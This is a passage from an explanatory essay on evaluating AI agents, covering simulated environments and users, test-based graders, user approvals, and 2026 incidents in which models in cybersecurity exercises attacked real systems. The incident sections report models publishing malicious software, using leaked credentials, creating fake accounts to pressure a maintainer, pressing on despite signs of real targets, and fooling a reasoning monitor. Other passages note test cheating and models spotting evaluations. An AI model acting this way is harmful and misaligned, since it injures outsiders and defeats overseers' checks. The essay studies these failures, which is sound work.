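The totals also combine many versions of the policy. In October 2025 NHTSA estimated that Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week. At that pace, the release that caused the school-bus error covered about 14 million miles before the fix began, or 5 per cent of the 271 million. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that such totals can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. The low crash rate is still strong evidence about ordinary city driving, but judging how the cars behave around school buses would require knowing how many stopped buses they met, and how many they passed, under each release.

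## How the check works for language-model agents

A language-model agent works through text. Software runs some of what the model writes as commands, which may edit a file, search a database or change a customer's booking. The software then adds the results to the text, and the model writes its next step. People check these agents much as they check self-driving cars, by watching, correcting and taking over. But everything reaches the agent as text, which is easy to make up, so an invented company can look much like a real one to the agent.

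### Simulators made of text

The state is the actual situation, including the contents of every file, the customer's real account and who owns the server the agent is connected to. The observation is the text so far, which consists of the instructions, the agent's earlier messages and the results of its commands. On long tasks this text becomes too long for the model to process at once, so the software has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. An action is the next message or command. The policy is the model, which assigns a probability to every possible continuation.

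A simulator for such an agent needs tools that respond to commands, users who make requests and a grader that gives the reward. Programming all this for every new kind of task is slow. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) replaced these programs with a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They gave it a description of the tools, the format of the tools' responses, one example of a completed task and everything the agent had done so far. The model then wrote what each tool might have returned.

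In one example, an agent serving airline customers requests a customer's details. The simulator has no customer database, so it invents an email address, a date of birth and a credit card to match the reservation mentioned earlier. When the task ends, o4-mini reads the whole exchange and gives a reward of 1 if it judges the task complete and 0 if not. A policy-gradient method uses these rewards to adjust the agent.

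Before this practice, the agents learned by imitating thousands of complete task records that o4-mini and GPT-5 had also made up. These are average scores for small open models, out of 100:

| Model and test | Original model | After imitation | After imitation and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, customer service | 23.8 | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, customer service | 14.7 | 40.1 | 42.8 |
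| Qwen2.5-7B, office software | 19.2 | 42.6 | 49.6 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. The made-up customer-service records were based on about 5,000 existing ones. Training Qwen3-8B on the existing ones alone gave a score of 35.7, so the made-up records added a good deal. But another language model, GPT-4.1, plays the customer in the customer-service test, so these agents moved from one simulation to another, like the Tartu cars in CARLA. A language-model simulator also tends to write what is plausible, so a case such as two customers sharing an account number will come up in the simulation only if the model happens to invent it.

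### How closely simulated users resemble people

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) present a system that turns a user's corrections into lasting rules for a coding agent. They tested it mostly with simulated users, so they first checked whether a simulated user objects when a real one would. For this check, five AI researchers supplied records of their work with agents, which provided 357 moments when a researcher had corrected the agent and 433 comparable moments when the researcher had not.

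The simulated user objected at 95 per cent of the moments when the researcher had, and stayed silent at 94 per cent of the others. But it identified the researcher's actual preference in only 67 per cent of the real corrections. If a researcher objects to leftover temporary files and the simulated user complains about the length of the report, the agent learns a rule the researcher didn't want.

Nearly half of the moments in the test were corrections, which makes the simulated user's objections look more reliable than they would if corrections were rarer. If only one moment in 20 called for a correction and the rates stayed the same, about 46 per cent of its objections would match a real one. Some of the unmatched objections might still be justified, because people overlook errors.

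In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri and colleagues compared agents' results with simulated users to their results with real ones. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played the customer in online-shopping tasks from an earlier version of the customer-service test. Agents did worse with simulated customers than with real ones on hard tasks, and better on moderately difficult ones. Simulated customers were the poorest substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Changing the language model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, more than any of the gains from practice in the table above.

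### Work that passes the tests

Automatic graders usually check code by running a set of tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has twice studied how well passing these tests predicts the judgement of the people who maintain the software. In 2025 it gave 18 real tasks from large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the tests in 38 per cent of attempts, but none of the passing work that METR reviewed was ready to use without changes. Typical faults were missing tests, poor formatting and code that would be hard to maintain.

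In a larger study in 2026, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions by agents and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. The maintainers also approved only 68 per cent of the human solutions that the projects had adopted, but METR's estimate of one half already adjusts for this strictness. The comparison is still somewhat harsh on the agents, which had no chance to revise their work in response to a review. The agents also dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

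The maintainers were judging qualities that the tests do not measure. Training that rewards an agent for passing tests gives it no incentive to acquire those qualities, just as the Tartu cars had no incentive to stop at stop signs. A pass also may not show whether the agent cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that every model in one of its analyses sometimes tried to cheat in security exercises.

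### Approving, interrupting and correcting

Most judgements of agents in daily use come from people trying to get work done. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had apparently stopped judging every step in advance and instead intervened when something looked wrong. A rising rate of interruptions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is getting worse.

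Users approve 93 per cent of the requests they receive, according to figures Anthropic published in March 2026. If one request in 200 is harmful, and a user turns down half of the harmful requests and 7 per cent of the harmless ones, an approval lowers the probability of harm only from 0.5 to about 0.27 per cent. If the user clicks "approve" without reading, the probability stays at 0.5 per cent. Even an attentive user often sees only the command and not its effects. Someone who approves "run the tests" may not know that the test script empties a database.

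Explicit corrections are more informative, but they are scarce. Zhou and colleagues reviewed two months of one person's work with coding agents, in 32 transcripts of about a million tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). They found 142 corrections that they could match to a mistake by the agent, or one for every 225,000 tokens.

An agent can also fail to follow a correction that is in its instructions. The team gave six models new tasks to which the person's earlier corrections applied. The agents followed 32 per cent of the applicable preferences without a reminder and 55 per cent when the instructions listed every preference. They followed 70 per cent when the instructions also said when each preference applied and a checker compared the agent's work with the preferences.

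*TellOnce* builds such rules and checks from conversation, without retraining the model. It must also set the scope of each correction. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" should lapse when the refactor ends, while the same request for "this project" should still apply afterwards. In one set of tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent using *TellOnce* violated a preference in 39 per cent of its answers, compared with 82 per cent under the best rival method, and did its tasks about equally well. However, a single model, GPT-6 Luna, simulated the users, ran the checks and scored the violations. If it misinterprets a preference in the same way in all three roles, it will score violations as compliance.

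### Real targets in simulated exercises

In 2026, several models harmed or tried to harm outsiders during security exercises. These exercises require a model to break into systems on a simulated network to find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

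Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into strangers' systems after its assigned target shut down, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Anthropic has studied the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, less closely.

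Anthropic judged this conduct unacceptable because it affected people outside the exercise, and because the models continued without properly checking whether it would. The two faults it identified were biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuing the task. The models did not pursue goals of their own or conceal what they had done.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) covers a July exercise in which the testers deliberately left internet access on. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. Mint also reports that UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times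 across seven models and found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The testers had not fully stated what conduct was acceptable. Anthropic's instructions did not specify which systems were in scope. Cyber Daily reports that UK AISI had thought it unnecessary to tell models with alignment training not to manipulate people, and that a faulty set-up had left the exercise with no apparent solution. These omissions and the faulty set-up help explain why a model would look outside the test environment, but not why it would continue after finding evidence that its targets were real.

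### Whether this was aliasing

If real and simulated systems had looked identical to the models, this would have been aliasing, and reading the text more carefully would not have helped. The evidence suggests they did not look identical to Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the result of each command by itself, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had treated about 1 per cent as real in its written reasoning.

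Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the software. When Anthropic added evidence that the systems were real, the model wrote that they might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. It went ahead with publishing in about 45 per cent of replays, with or without the evidence. Mythos 5 resembles the car that can perceive ambulances but has learned to ignore them, because the evidence changed what it wrote but not how often it went ahead.

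Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical report on the UK AISI incident. They edited the summary the model continued its work from, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. Once they had added about four, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the summary also told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. This is a large drop, although with so few replays the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

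In Anthropic's replays, by contrast, a plain statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the software by its original route. The statement's position may explain the difference, because Anthropic put it in the latest command result, while UK AISI put its edits in a summary of earlier work. A reminder of the limits of the exercise stopped the model in 90 per cent of replays when it came last in the text, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. As with the coding preferences, including the instruction in the text did not ensure that the model followed it.

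The other models made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Nothing in the text available to it showed whether the company had agreed to the attack. It attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. When such information is missing, the agent should ask or hold back, but Opus 4.7 almost never questioned its assumption.

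The internal research model had mixed evidence about whether its environment was real. Security certificates were genuine, but some replies came back implausibly fast. After testing its surroundings at length, it concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet, and it reached the same conclusion in 75 per cent of replays. Separate copies judged that 66 per cent of the same evidence pointed to a real environment, while the model itself had judged only 31 per cent that way. Its conclusion was mostly a misjudgement, though some of the evidence was ambiguous. Its decision to stop was partly luck. In replays from the moment it recognised the company's name, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

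A case reported by OpenAI may be closer to aliasing. According to Mint, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a real website that OpenAI says the model mistook for part of the simulation. But Anthropic gave a similar explanation in July for its own incidents, then withdrew it in September, after the replays, because it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment whose records none of the models tested could reliably tell from those of real use. A model that can't tell the difference can still weigh the risk. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 mid-run, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent when asked why it was proceeding. By the cost rule for questions, if harming an outsider is a thousand times as bad as asking, the model should ask whenever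 that chance is above 0.1 per cent.

Giving a model a way to stop can change its behavior. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target had shut down.

### Asking the model, and reading its reasons

If a supervisor asks an agent whether its next action is acceptable, even a correct answer is weak evidence of what the agent will do in the middle of a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven models, and six often went ahead with an attack in situations where, when asked, they answered that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in three of them.

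A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can make the same mistake as the agent. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Filters that block dangerous requests in a released model would have stopped all three incidents Anthropic studied closely, but testers had switched them off to measure what the models could do.

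Anthropic did not find a single cause in the models' training. Biased reasoning occurred during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on. Practice in environments where every reachable system is a permitted target could teach a model to ignore signs that a situation is real, but nobody has shown that it did so here. The tests before release had a clear gap, because they had never combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added tests of this kind.

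In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time, and only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Such a model might behave well with real people, or it might say that they are simulated too. Opus 5.5 never attacked in UK AISI's replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often recognised that its conduct might be under test. They recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has correctly identified the simulation, because some models also describe their surroundings as simulated in real use.
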